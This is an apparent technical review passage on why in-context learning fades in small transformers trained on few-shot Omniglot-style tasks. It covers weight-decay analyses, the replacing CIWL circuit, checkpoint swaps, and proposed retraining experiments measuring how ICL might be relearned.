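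We can use the same numbers to judge whether a low ICL score means that the copying circuit is missing or that the MLP outweighs it. For a new item, the MLP has no correct answer, but it still outputs a logit with a random sign. Nguyen and Reddy assumed in their appendix that this logit is about as large as for trained items. If so, copying determines the answer as long as *w* is greater than φ. With λ = 0.01, φ overtakes *w* when both are just under 2, and the ICL score should then fall to chance. At that point *w* still has more than half its original strength. So in this model, the MLP outweighs the head first, and the copying strength decays afterwards.

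### Which weights the penalty falls on

Put side by side, the results follow a pattern.

| Experiment | Main target of the penalty | What happened to ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 12 layers | None | Faded |
| Same | All weights, moderate penalty | Persisted for the whole run |
| Same | All weights, λ above about 0.0001 | Faded |
| Same | MLPs only | Faded less |
| Same | Image network only | Faded less |
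| Same | Attention only | Faded |
| Nguyen and Reddy, one layer | Almost none | Persisted |
| Same | Mainly attention | Faded |

A penalty on the weights that store labels protects ICL, and a penalty on the weights that match and copy does not. The remaining case is a penalty on everything, and a rough calculation that goes beyond both papers suggests why it should help ICL. Suppose that each of the *K* items has its own stored logit *v*, under a penalty μ, while one copying strength *w* serves all items, under a penalty λ. Each item is the target only once in *K* sequences, so its stored logit receives 1/*K* of the push that *w* receives. If *e* is the remaining error, the balance points are *w* = *e*/λ and *v* = *e*/(*K*μ), and therefore

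$$\frac{w}{v}=\frac{K\mu}{\lambda}.$$

With equal penalties and 10,000 items, copying ends up 10,000 times stronger than storage. In their minimal model, Nguyen and Reddy used a penalty of 10⁻¹⁰ on the MLP and, to produce the fade, raised the penalty on the head to 10⁻³. Copying then ends up only 1/1,000 as strong as storage. A real MLP shares weights among items, so its disadvantage under an equal penalty must be much smaller than a factor of *K*. But an equal penalty should still favor copying, and this gives "lower norm" a concrete meaning, which is that the weight norm needed for copying doesn't grow with the number of items.

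The pattern has limits. The attention-only run by Singh and colleagues shows only that this penalty failed to help, because ICL in their network also faded without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy cautioned that in larger networks the head's output may pass through MLPs, so a penalty on MLPs could slow both strategies. Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade in attention-only networks again in 2025, but they described no weight penalty. Those networks had no MLPs and the image network was frozen, so a penalty could not have separated the two strategies by layer type.

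A weight penalty therefore causes the fade in some networks, but the fade must have another cause in others. A difference between the tasks may explain this. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the target is an exact copy of a context item, so matching can become almost perfect and ICL can push the loss towards zero. In the Omniglot task, the query is usually a different drawing from those in the context. If matching stays slightly imprecise there, as Singh and colleagues conjectured, stored labels have an advantage even without a weight penalty.

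Later work from Reddy's group also attributes the advantage to the data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks to predict sequences from *K* random processes, each with its own table of transition probabilities. A network can estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which also works for new processes, or it can recognize the process and recall its table. Recall needs less of the sequence, so it gives a lower training loss. At intermediate *K*, the general strategy appeared and then gave way to recall, a shift they interpreted as a form of overfitting. The general strategy lasted longer as *K* grew, and they estimated a threshold above which it would last indefinitely.

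### What the fade leaves behind in the minimal model

The matching sharpness β matters most for restoring ICL. If the fade removes only *w*, the network can still find the right item but no longer uses it. If β is gone too, the network has to relearn the whole procedure.

Nguyen and Reddy's work doesn't settle which of these happened. They derived the fade with a penalty on *w* alone. In that case β should survive, because the data push it up as long as *w* is positive and nothing pulls it down. The caption of their plot of the fade also mentions only a penalty on *w*. But their appendix gives a penalty of 10⁻³ on both *w* and β for that plot, and a later calculation there assumes that both are close to zero after the fade. The close fit of the loss curves doesn't show whether β survived, because a head with *w* near zero contributes almost nothing whatever β is.

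The difference should show up in retraining, although this is an inference from their equations, not a result they reported. Suppose the faded network now trains with the penalty off on fresh items, each used only once, so that memorizing doesn't help. Suppose also that the MLP doesn't change and outputs +10 or −10 at random for these items.

- If β is still large, the MLP is wrong on half the items, so *w* immediately grows at about 0.5 per unit of time. It reaches 10, the point at which copying outweighs the MLP, after about 22 units.
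- If β and *w* are both zero, the head spreads its attention evenly over 100 items, and neither number can grow quickly until the other has. Nguyen and Reddy's formula for the length of this plateau, *N*√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β, gives about 250 units. After that, *w* still has to outgrow the MLP.

Relearning would thus be more than ten times faster if the sharpness survived. ICL would not return on the original items whether or not it survived, because with φ = 10 the remaining error produces a gradient on *w* about 10,000 times weaker than fresh items do.

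If the penalty also covers β, then β shrinks exponentially once the MLP has memorized the labels, halving every 69 time units for λ = 0.01. Starting from 8, β would fall to 4 after 69 units, and the copy's share of attention would drop from 97 to 36 percent. After another 69 units, the share would be 7 percent. A network retrained soon after the fade should therefore recover ICL quickly, while one left to train much longer first should go through the full plateau. Retraining from several checkpoints after the fade could test this.

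Evidence from other networks is mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues' one-head network resembles this one, and its final weights suggest that more than the copying strength had changed. Bernstein and colleagues' regression networks look more like the outvoted stage, since deleting part of an MLP's weights restored some ICL.

### Adding a penalty after the fade

The minimal model also suggests that penalizing the MLP's weights late in training could restore ICL without new data. As the MLP's stored logits shrink, φ falls, the error grows, and *w* should rise back through the values in the table, from 0.005 towards 3.4. If β has decayed, the network would first have to pass through the plateau again.

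No published few-shot experiment appears to have tried this, so the known benefit of L2 is prevention.

The nearest evidence comes from a different task. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained two-layer transformers to apply two of eight fixed rearrangements of 16 symbols, one after the other. The test used pairs of rearrangements that had not occurred together in training. Without weight decay, the networks memorized the training pairs and scored 0.15 on the new ones. With weight decay throughout the 20,000 steps, they scored 0.91.

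Ali then switched weight decay on for only a quarter of training, at four times the strength. It had no effect when applied in the first quarter, but raised the score to 0.93 in the second and to 0.74 in the last. The paper's list of contributions gives chance level for the last quarter, which contradicts its detailed results. Separate runs without decay were still near 0.15 after 15,000 steps, so the late penalty apparently moved networks away from a memorized solution they had already reached. A shorter, stronger burst late in training reached only 0.50. Each average comes from three runs.

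The result makes a late penalty worth trying on a network that has lost ICL, but it did not test recovery, because Ali's networks had never had the general ability. The effect also depends on the task. On modular arithmetic, well-tuned constant decay produced grokking five times faster than decay limited to one period. No schedule worked on a language-like test of composition.

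## What replaced in-context learning, and which parts it reused

In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, copying from the context and recalling stored labels use separate weights. Singh and colleagues found in 2025, however, that the strategy that replaced ICL in their two-layer transformer reused ICL's second-layer attention heads. Those heads kept working after ICL faded, but first-layer heads stopped supplying the information that ICL needs.

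### A gradual change of strategy

After an initial plateau, the second-layer induction heads formed and the ICL score jumped. The flip score peaked soon afterwards, so the network mostly followed the context at that point, although CIWL, the hybrid strategy, was already developing.

From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000, at 32 sequences per step), the network scored above chance on both the ICL test and the CIWL test. Meanwhile, the flip score fell below 0.5 and eventually reached 0. A flip score of 0.5 can come from guessing, but because the network was above chance on the other two tests, here it means that both strategies worked and were about equally strong. CIWL was then the stronger strategy for a while before ICL disappeared.

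After this period, the network had almost no pure IWL. Even when the team extended the run to 16 times its length, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08 percent. Chance is 0.008 percent, so this could be a trace of IWL or noise.

In a more sensitive measurement, the team switched off every attention head, so that the output depended on the query alone, and compared the scores of the two labels in the context. The correct label scored higher 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network's weights therefore contain a weak direct link from drawings to labels. But removing this link while leaving the heads intact lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7 to 96.7 percent.

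### How CIWL finds the label

Take the CIWL test sequence C 23, Y 24, X, where X had the label 23 throughout training. The network answers 23 in four steps:

1. At the position of 23, first-layer heads attend mainly to 23 itself and write information about that label into the residual stream.
2. At the final X, a second-layer head computes its query vector from X.
3. This vector matches the key at 23's position, because training has linked X with 23. The drawing next to 23 makes little difference.
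4. The head copies 23 to the output.

Singh and colleagues call the second-layer heads "skip-trigram-copiers". The trigram is "23 … X → 23", where other elements can come between 23 and X. If 23 is missing from the context, the head has nothing to copy, so the network fails the IWL test even though it has learned the association.

The attention patterns fit this description. At the end of training, each second-layer head gave on average about 80 percent of its attention to the label that went with the query in training, whether that label was in the first pair or the second.

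To check that this attention controls the answer, the team switched off all but one of the second-layer heads and set how that head's attention was divided between the two labels. The more attention they gave the correct label, the more often the network predicted it. This was true for each of the eight heads, so the heads copy whichever label they attend to.

The team also removed connections one at a time and measured accuracy on the CIWL test.

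| Removed from the trained network | CIWL accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| First layer's direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| First layer's input to second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| First layer's input to second-layer values | 59.3% |
| First layer's input to second-layer keys | 57.5% |
| All attention heads | 62.5% |

The first layer contributes almost nothing directly to the answer, but the second layer depends heavily on it. Keys determine which position a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from there. Without the first layer's input to either, the network did no better than with no attention, so the little accuracy left may come from the direct path.

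The task alone doesn't explain this dependence, because CIWL does not require two layers. A one-layer network that the team trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well, though it never acquired ICL. In the two-layer network, a second-layer head could in principle read the labels straight from their embeddings. Singh and colleagues attribute the dependence to CIWL sharing its second layer with ICL, which cannot work without the first layer.

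It is less clear how the eight heads divide the work. Their average attention patterns look alike, but the patterns can differ a great deal on individual sequences. Artificially sharpening a head's attention improved its performance when it was the only one active in its layer, but often made the whole network worse when the other heads were active too.

The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024, by contrast, had effects that added up. Each head in the newer network works with vectors of only eight numbers, and the team suspects that the layer stores its 12,800 associations in superposition, meaning that many associations share the same few dimensions. They call the evidence preliminary. If they are right, testing the layer as a whole makes more sense than deleting single heads.

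### The first layer changes and the second does not

The flip sequence X 24, Y 23, X shows how the same second layer can serve both ICL and CIWL. First-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing before it under ICL, and to the label itself under CIWL.

| Position | Information from the first layer under ICL | Under CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| 24, which follows X | This drawing of X | A typical Y |
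| 23, which follows Y | This drawing of Y | A typical X |
| Output when the second layer matches X | 24 | 23 |

In both cases, the second layer finds the label position that carries information resembling X and copies the label from that position. The cases differ only in the information those positions carry.

The "typical" entries are a hypothesis that Singh and colleagues could not easily verify, partly because of the suspected superposition. They believe the first-layer heads learn to translate each label into something like the average embedding of its class. They did measure the change in attention directly. Most of the first layer's attention from label positions goes either to the preceding drawing or to the label itself, and the balance shifts from the drawing to the label.

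In the most closely analyzed run, three of the eight first-layer heads attended to preceding drawings. Deleting those three from checkpoints near the ICL peak reduced the ICL score to chance.

Judging by attention alone, the second-layer heads also appear to change. On flip sequences, they first attend to the label that follows the matching drawing, and later in training to the other label. This reversal could come from new second-layer weights or from new input to unchanged weights. To find out which, the team built hybrid networks from checkpoints of the same run.

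One experiment combined the second layer and output weights from the end of training with the embeddings and first layer of each earlier checkpoint. After the initial flat stretch of training, the hybrids scored much like the original checkpoints on every test. The final second layer came from a network that no longer showed ICL, but it still performed ICL when paired with a first layer from the period when the network did.

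In the other experiment, the team combined the first half of the network (the embeddings and first layer) from one checkpoint with the second half from later checkpoints. The hybrids kept behaving like the checkpoint that supplied the first half, which Singh and colleagues also report in their conference slides. When the first layer came from the ICL period, the network still used ICL even if its second layer came from long after ICL had faded.

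Changing the weights in half of the network is enough to restore ICL without further training, while the other half keeps its weights from the end of training.

The half that has to change is large, though. It includes the embeddings of 12,800 labels, which at 64 numbers each come to 819,200 numbers, while the attention heads of one layer have only about 16,000 weights. The swaps show that the decisive change is in the first half, and the attention measurements suggest that it is in the heads, but changes in the label embeddings may also matter. Swapping the first-layer heads while keeping the final embeddings would separate the two effects.

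Singh and colleagues called the relationship between ICL and CIWL "strategy coopetition", after the game theory term for rivals that both compete and cooperate. ICL and CIWL compete in the first layer, where a head cannot attend fully to both the preceding drawing and the label. They cooperate in the second layer, because training that improves matching and copying for one strategy can also help the other. Part of the evidence for cooperation is that second-layer weights from a CIWL network let ICL develop quickly during retraining.

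### Why the change can happen without errors

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the network can move from one strategy to the other while still answering training sequences correctly. Suppose the first layer gives a share *p* of its attention at each label to the preceding drawing and the remaining 1 − *p* to the label itself. Suppose also that both kinds of information match the query equally well, and that a full match raises a label's attention score by *m* points. The correct label then leads the other one by the following amount.

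| Test | Sequence | Correct label | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | X 23, Y 24, X | 23 | *m* |
| ICL | X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | *pm* |
| CIWL | C 23, Y 24, X | 23 | (1 − *p*)*m* |
| Flip | X 24, Y 23, X | 24 | (2*p* − 1)*m* |

On training data, the preceding drawing and the label always belong to the same class, so every mixture gives the same lead. The first layer can therefore move gradually from *p* = 1 to *p* = 0 without the network making more mistakes along the way.

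The calculation also reproduces the overlap. At *p* = 0.3, the lead is 0.3*m* on the ICL test and 0.7*m* on the CIWL test, so the network can pass both if other influences are weak. On the flip test the lead is −0.4*m*, and the network follows its stored associations. At *p* = 0, the lead on the ICL test is zero, and ICL contributes nothing that CIWL could outweigh.

In this picture, the two kinds of information are equally good, so nothing pushes *p* in either direction. In the real network, something favors CIWL. Context drawings vary from one sequence to the next but labels don't, and Singh and colleagues changed the training data to test whether this difference matters.

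### What is left of the ICL circuit

After in-context learning fades, the second layer still matches and copies. But the link from each label to the preceding drawing is missing, because the first-layer heads that supplied it now attend mainly to the labels themselves.

Only two of the induction circuit's three parts therefore survive in this network, and both are still in use. If all three were intact and CIWL merely outweighed them, removing CIWL should bring ICL back, as a similar deletion partly did in Bernstein and colleagues' regression networks.

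The same approach should fail here. Deleting the second-layer heads that carry out CIWL would also delete the matching and copying that ICL needs. Deleting the first-layer heads in which each token attends to itself would leave the labels with no information about the drawings before them. Restoring ICL requires giving the labels that information, either by putting back earlier weights or by retraining the first layer.

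The surviving second layer is not necessarily left over from ICL. In another run, the team prevented first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token throughout training. ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed on nearly its usual schedule. Working second-layer heads are therefore not evidence that a network once had ICL, and past ICL does not necessarily explain everything those heads later make possible.

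The team retrained the network from the same starting weights with the three important first-layer heads switched off from the beginning. ICL still emerged, only slightly later, so other heads can learn the missing step of attending to the preceding drawing. A network that regained ICL might therefore use different heads than before.

ICL also faded somewhat more slowly in that run, which doesn't fit easily with a simple account of the competition. If the strategies compete for a limited number of first-layer heads, having five instead of eight should make the competition stronger. Perhaps the smaller first layer also slowed CIWL, but Singh and colleagues don't explain the result.

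It is also unclear how much the first-layer heads have changed. The checkpoint swaps replaced both the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies. A more precise test would keep all the final weights and clamp the attention of the first-layer heads to the preceding drawings. If ICL returned, the heads could still pass on information about drawings, and only where they attend would need repair. If it didn't, the first layer would have to relearn what to copy as well. Singh and colleagues have used this kind of clamping, but they did not report it for a network that had lost ICL.

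### Other networks may keep different parts

The analysis covers one small design, and some of its features may make the first-layer switch unusually easy. In two-layer attention-only networks, ICL emerged only when the networks learned their own position embeddings (the vectors that mark where each element stands in the input), and not with the common sinusoidal or rotary embeddings. The team suspects that without learned positions, the first layer has trouble learning to attend to the preceding token, though larger networks do learn this. The context also contains only two labels, so a head has to learn just two links to a preceding token.

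Adding MLPs produced similar curves in the main setting, but MLPs could weaken the sharing by providing a separate path for stored associations. Consistent with this, the two-layer networks with MLPs showed considerably more pure IWL when there were few classes and few drawings per class.

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a different task, predicting sequences of states from random processes. When there were roughly 94 to 7,000 processes, the transformers changed from a general strategy to recall, and the first layer was the half that survived.

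The general strategy used a form of induction circuit. The first layer attended to the previous state, and the second layer found earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what had followed them. After the change to recall, the first layer still attended to the previous state, but the second layer spread its attention over the whole sequence instead of looking for matches, and averaged information about pairs of neighboring states. The resulting vector identified the process, and the final MLP used it to recall the right probabilities.

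To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence produced by one process and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then made predictions for the first process.

Both networks kept the part of in-context learning that their new strategy could use. CIWL finds a label in the context and copies it, so matching and copying remained. Recognizing a random process requires information about neighboring states, so attention to the previous state remained. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the same repair would not work in every network. Gibson and colleagues' networks would need their second-layer matching restored, and a first layer from earlier in training would probably help them little.

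In large language models, some induction heads change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed individual heads through the training of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. From about step 16,000, the models developed function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Many of these had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as they took on the new function.

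In these models, accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt kept rising throughout training, so ICL did not fade. The function-vector heads contributed more to this accuracy than the remaining induction heads. A head that stops behaving like an induction head is therefore not evidence that a model is losing ICL.

Yin and Steinhardt could not be certain whether these heads had abandoned induction or combined it with other functions. They measured induction by where a head attends on repeated random text. In Singh and colleagues' network, second-layer attention reversed on flip sequences even though the second layer's weights had barely changed in function. Similar checkpoint swaps might show whether changes in earlier layers explain some of the falling scores in Pythia, although Pythia has many more layers.

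There is also some evidence that language models use separate circuitry for ICL and stored knowledge, which share circuitry in the small network. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three pretrained models and found a circuit much like the one for ICL on Omniglot. Middle-layer heads write the class of each example into the position of its label, and later heads use that information to find the right label. The circuit still worked when the labels were words with relevant meanings, but it carried only the influence of the examples on the answer. The influence of the words' meanings came from outside the circuit. If stored knowledge is processed separately in those models, it could override ICL without changing the first half of the circuit, and a complete ICL circuit would be more likely to survive.

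## Retraining after the fade

After ICL fades in the two-layer network, the second layer can still match and copy. In 2025, Singh and colleagues tested whether this remaining ability helps a network learn ICL on data where no other strategy works. They also tested whether ICL appears when a network that already relies on CIWL, the hybrid strategy, trains on ordinary bursty data.

The "ICL-only" data give each character a new label in every sequence. One sequence might be X 310, Y 77, X, with 310 as the correct answer, and a later sequence might label X as 5. The weights therefore have no fixed link between characters and labels to store. The "CIWL-only" data consist of sequences like those in the CIWL test, such as C 23, Y 24, X.

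As in the checkpoint swaps, the first half of the network is the embeddings and first layer, and the second half is the second layer and output weights.

| First half | Second half | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, free to change | Fresh, free to change | ICL-only | Long plateau |
| Fresh, free to change | From the end of the faded bursty run, frozen | ICL-only | ICL appeared quickly |
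| Fresh, free to change | From a CIWL-only run, frozen | ICL-only | ICL appeared only with weights from about 10 to 32 million sequences into that run |
| From a CIWL-only run, free to change | From the same checkpoint, free to change | Bursty | Brief ICL from early checkpoints, none from late ones |

### A second half from a faded network

The fresh network stalled on the ICL-only data at a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69, where the network guesses between the two labels in the context. Singh and colleagues had seen the same plateau in 2024 with only 50 characters.

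The stall is surprising because ICL appears within a few million sequences on bursty data, even though bursty data don't require it. The team concluded that ICL is easier to learn when another strategy also works. On bursty data, a network can reduce its loss by developing CIWL, which also builds the matching and copying that ICL needs.

To test this, they took the second half of a network whose ICL had faded and clamped it, so that only the first half could learn. With this second half in place, the network learned ICL quickly on the ICL-only data.

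The 2024 toy model, in which three parts multiply together, shows why this could make such a difference. Suppose the parts are single numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, which each have a correct value of 1 and start at 0.01. Gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − *abc*)² takes about 100 units of time to bring all three to 0.99. If *b* and *c* are already correct, *a* reaches 0.99 in about 5 units, because its gradient no longer contains two tiny factors.

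The heads in the first half still had to learn to link each label to the drawing before it, and the label embeddings there had to learn to work with a copying mechanism that could not adapt to them.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a similar transfer between tasks. A model first learned to match and copy random vectors. The experimenters then froze its attention layers and MLPs and trained the remaining weights on Omniglot sequences with random labels. The model learned this task too, so matching and copying can work on inputs very different from those the model first learned them on.

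### Second halves that never took part in ICL

The clamped second half came from a network that had once used ICL, so it might have been useful only because of that period. To check, Singh and colleagues trained a network on CIWL-only data, where ICL doesn't help. They took the second half from various checkpoints of this run, clamped it, and trained a first half on ICL-only data as before.

ICL appeared only when the second half's weights came from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the CIWL-only run, a range the team found by binary search. Earlier weights had presumably not yet learned to match and copy, and the team thinks later ones had become too specialized for CIWL.

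A second half that has never taken part in ICL can therefore still help a network learn it. So if a faded network regained ICL sooner than a fresh one learned it, the advantage might come entirely from CIWL rather than from any trace of the old ability.

The second half of the network still supported ICL when its weights came from the end of the bursty run, but not when they came from late in the CIWL-only run. One possible reason is that the two kinds of data train the second layer differently. In bursty data, the correct label always follows a drawing of the right character, so the second layer can respond to information about that drawing without harm. In CIWL-only data, the drawing before the correct label always shows the wrong character, so the network does better if its second layer ignores that information.

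If so, how long the reusable parts last depends on what the network trains on after the fade. It may also depend on how long the network trains, but the team reports no clamped test using a second half taken from the end of the extended bursty run.

### Why bursty data did not bring ICL back

In the last experiment, the team took whole networks from the CIWL-only run and, without freezing any part of them, continued training them on bursty data, which either strategy can solve. Networks from early checkpoints developed ICL for a while before CIWL took over again. Networks from later checkpoints, in which CIWL had fully formed, kept using CIWL and never developed ICL.

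This is compatible with the quick learning under clamping because the data differ. On ICL-only data, a network can't get past the plateau without ICL, so the gradient towards ICL is strong. On bursty data, a network with CIWL already gives the correct label a high probability, and the small remaining error provides almost no gradient towards a second solution. Moving the first layer's attention from the labels back to the preceding drawings would not noticeably improve the network's answers, and the earlier fade suggests it would make them slightly worse.

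The main bursty run is the best evidence for this explanation. The second half of the network from the end of that run supports ICL when a new first half is trained on ICL-only data. Yet with the same weights, CIWL remained dominant when the team kept training the original network on bursty data, so an unusable second layer can't be why ICL failed to return.

The late CIWL-only checkpoints are harder to interpret. The retraining data may not have favored ICL, but the networks' second layers may also have become unsuitable for it, as the clamped tests suggest. A checkpoint from between 10 and 32 million sequences could separate the two causes if its CIWL was already strong. Its second layer would still be usable, so if ICL failed to appear on bursty data, the data would be the more likely cause. The CIWL-only networks had also never had ICL, so the experiment shows only that CIWL can block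 ICL from forming, not that it can stop ICL from returning.

A transformer that relies on stored labels can still develop ICL. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on an Omniglot task with two possible labels. With 100 characters, the networks first relied on stored labels and later switched to ICL, with nothing frozen and no change in the training procedure.

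The difference is that each label in this task had a 0.05 percent chance of flipping at every step, or about 25 flips over the 50,000 steps of training. Stored labels therefore kept going out of date, while the labels shown in the context were correct 95 percent of the time, so the networks probably continued to benefit from using the context. Ku and colleagues did not start from networks that had lost ICL, so ICL was appearing for the first time. But the result supports the view that an established strategy of relying on stored labels blocks ICL only as long as the data let that strategy work well.

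Singh and colleagues also considered whether ICL appears only because the random starting weights happen to be close to an ICL solution. They compared this to the "lottery ticket" idea, in which a lucky part of the initial network is responsible for most of the trained network's performance. If ICL did depend on a lucky start, retraining might fail because the faded network has moved far from it.

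In-context learning probably does not depend on one particular initialization, because it also emerged from different starting weights, and even without the three first-layer attention heads that had produced it in the main run.

CIWL also developed in the run where the team blocked ICL throughout training, which contradicts the hypothesis that ICL is a necessary stage on the way to CIWL. The network from that run is a useful control for a relearning experiment because it has CIWL but never had ICL. If every CIWL network had once had ICL, it would be impossible to tell what that history contributes.

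### Retraining a whole network

None of these experiments takes a complete network that has lost ICL and briefly trains it on data that require ICL. The closest one keeps only the second half of the network and freezes it. No published work on few-shot classification appears to have retrained the whole network, so it is unknown whether a faded network would recover this way, or how quickly.

The clamped result could underestimate or overestimate how hard it is to retrain the whole network. A faded network has an advantage over the clamped one because its label embeddings already fit its copying mechanism. But its first-layer heads attend to the labels themselves, and redirecting them may take longer than training fresh heads.

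An unfrozen second layer is also at risk. Suppose a faded network sees X 310, Y 77, X. Neither label belongs to X, but its stored associations will still favor one of them, say by 2 points. The favored label is wrong half the time, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{2})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-2})\approx1.13.$$

The network could lower this loss to 0.69 just by giving the two labels equal probability. The quickest way might be to weaken the matching or copying in the second layer, which would damage the parts that ICL needs before the first layer could use them. Clamping prevents this. A researcher could compare retraining with the second half frozen, trainable throughout, or trainable only after the first layer has adapted.

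Whole-model retraining was tried earlier on language models. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied Google's PaLM models in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. These models could to some extent follow examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews marked "negative", but they lost this ability during instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks described in words. The team then fine-tuned them on examples from 22 datasets, with arbitrary symbols in place of the meaningful labels.

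Accuracy on flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion-parameter model, and 34.0 in the 540-billion-parameter model. The tuning included no flipped labels and took 4,000 steps for the two smaller models and 1,000 for the largest. On average, the tuned models did at least as well as the models had before instruction tuning.

That is a restoration in the sense that a score fell and then recovered, but average accuracy on flipped labels was still not significantly better than random guessing. The instruction-tuned models had scored far below chance because they kept giving the usual labels, so merely relying less on the labels' normal meanings could raise their score to chance.

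Weaker prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also improved on new tasks with arbitrary labels and no instructions. On these tasks, the 62-billion-parameter model rose from 50.5 to 60.3 percent, while guessing would score 42.4 percent. However, Wei and colleagues did not compare how fast the ability recovered with how fast a model that had never had it would learn it. Their models had also lost the ability because the training data changed, whereas ICL in the few-shot task fades on unchanging data.

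Fine-tuning can also improve the use of context in a model that has not been through such a loss. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports this for GPT-2 and unfamiliar words. A better score alone therefore doesn't show that an earlier ability survived.

### A return without any intervention

Ordinary bursty data restored ICL in one of Singh and colleagues' settings, a two-layer network with MLPs trained on 12,800 classes with five drawings each.

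Both the MLPs and the small number of drawings per class seem to matter, because the team saw no such return in the corresponding network without MLPs or in one with MLPs and the usual 20 drawings per class.

The result limits how far the explanation based on bursty data applies. These data did not effectively push the attention-only network back towards ICL, but something pushed the network with MLPs back. The MLPs may have gradually taken over the stored associations, leaving the first layer free to attend to the preceding drawings again. The stored associations may also have been less reliable for some characters, since each class had only five drawings. Both ideas are guesses because the team did not analyze the circuits in this run.

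Checkpoint swaps could test whether ICL returned because the first layer switched back. If so, combining a first layer from the period of the return with a second half from the period when ICL was absent should produce ICL. If it didn't, the network might have built a different circuit the second time.

A researcher who retrained this network on new data and saw ICL come back would also need to train an identical copy on the old data for comparison, since ICL might have come back without the new data.

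### How a head start shrinks in another task

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured relearning after different amounts of forgetting. Their networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that used only half its rules.

The grammar builds a sequence of 16 tokens from a single symbol in four rounds, replacing every symbol with a pair of symbols in each round. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six permitted replacements. A four-layer transformer with 12.6 million parameters trained on this grammar for a million steps, then for up to 10 million more steps on sequences that used only three of the six replacements for each symbol.

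The deleted rules' share of the network's output soon fell from one half to nearly zero at every level of the grammar, but the network could still interpret them. When the team replaced part of the context with a deleted alternative that had the same meaning, the network's internal representation barely changed, and it still predicted the continuation well. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

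To measure relearning, the team took checkpoints from throughout the second phase, reset the optimizer, and trained each checkpoint on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 percent of the rules used at a given level, compared with 50 percent in the full grammar. As a baseline, they trained a network from random weights the same way.

| Checkpoint | Lowest level of the grammar | Two middle levels | Top level |
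|---|---|---|---|
| After the rules left the output, before their representations decayed | Slower than a fresh network | Faster | Faster, by the largest factor |
| At the end, after the representations had decayed | Slower | Slower | Still faster |

Relearning took longer the later it started. When it started early, the trained network had an advantage over a fresh one except at the lowest level, because a fresh network learns that level in very few steps, while the trained network must first undo the suppression.

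The relearning times come from a single random seed, so their exact values may be unreliable. They also began to rise while the representations were still intact. During that period, the network was making the deleted rules less and less probable, and this took longer to reverse. Relearning speed therefore doesn't prove whether the underlying ability survived.

Luo and colleagues used a better control in an experiment with natural language. They trained a transformer with about 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then on English alone for up to 100,000 steps. Finally, they returned it to mixed text for 10,000 steps and tracked its loss on French. They compared it with a fresh network and with one trained only on English.

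After 100 steps of English-only training, the network recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took much longer and did little better than the English-only control, which had never learned French. Both networks still learned French faster than the fresh network did. Most of the first network's advantage over the fresh one came from general knowledge of language, but without the control it would have looked like a trace of the lost French.

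The team attributes the slow loss to random drift of the weights. The optimizer, Adam, takes steps of roughly constant size η. After *t* steps, the distance covered is proportional to η*t* if the steps all point in the same direction, and to η√*t* if their directions are random. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Across three learning rates, the time to suppress deleted rules scaled as 1/η, while the time to lose their representations scaled as 1/η².

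The same process could affect a network that has lost ICL, though probably not all parts equally. CIWL still uses the second layer's matching and copying, so drift that damaged them would raise the loss, and training would correct it. But training would not correct drift that damaged any ability the first-layer heads still have to pass on information about the preceding drawing. A head start that depends on the second layer might therefore last a long time, while one that depends on the first layer would shrink.

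Luo and colleagues also found that weight decay during the second phase could speed up the loss of the representations, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it. In few-shot networks, adding weight decay after the fade might weaken the stored associations that replaced ICL, but it might also erase whatever would make ICL easier to relearn.

Luo and colleagues caused the forgetting by removing rules from the data, whereas ICL remains useful for predicting bursty data even after it fades. In their network, the representations of the deleted rules also remained intact after the initial suppression, but in the two-layer few-shot network, the first layer has already stopped performing its role in ICL by the time the score reaches chance.

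### The same measurement for few-shot classification

A comparable experiment would retrain several post-fade checkpoints of the two-layer network on ICL-only data, with nothing frozen. It would measure how many sequences each checkpoint needs to reach a fixed ICL score. Luo and colleagues set their threshold at 90 percent of the way to the target, which corresponds to a score of 0.95 when chance is 0.5. The extended bursty run would provide checkpoints from soon after the fade to many times later in training.

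The choice of comparison networks matters most.

| Starting network | What its relearning time would show |
|---|---|
| Random weights | How long ICL takes to learn from nothing |
| Trained on bursty data with ICL blocked, then unblocked | The head start that CIWL alone provides |
| Faded, at several ages | The total head start, and how quickly it shrinks |
| At the peak of ICL | How quickly a network with working ICL adapts to the new data |

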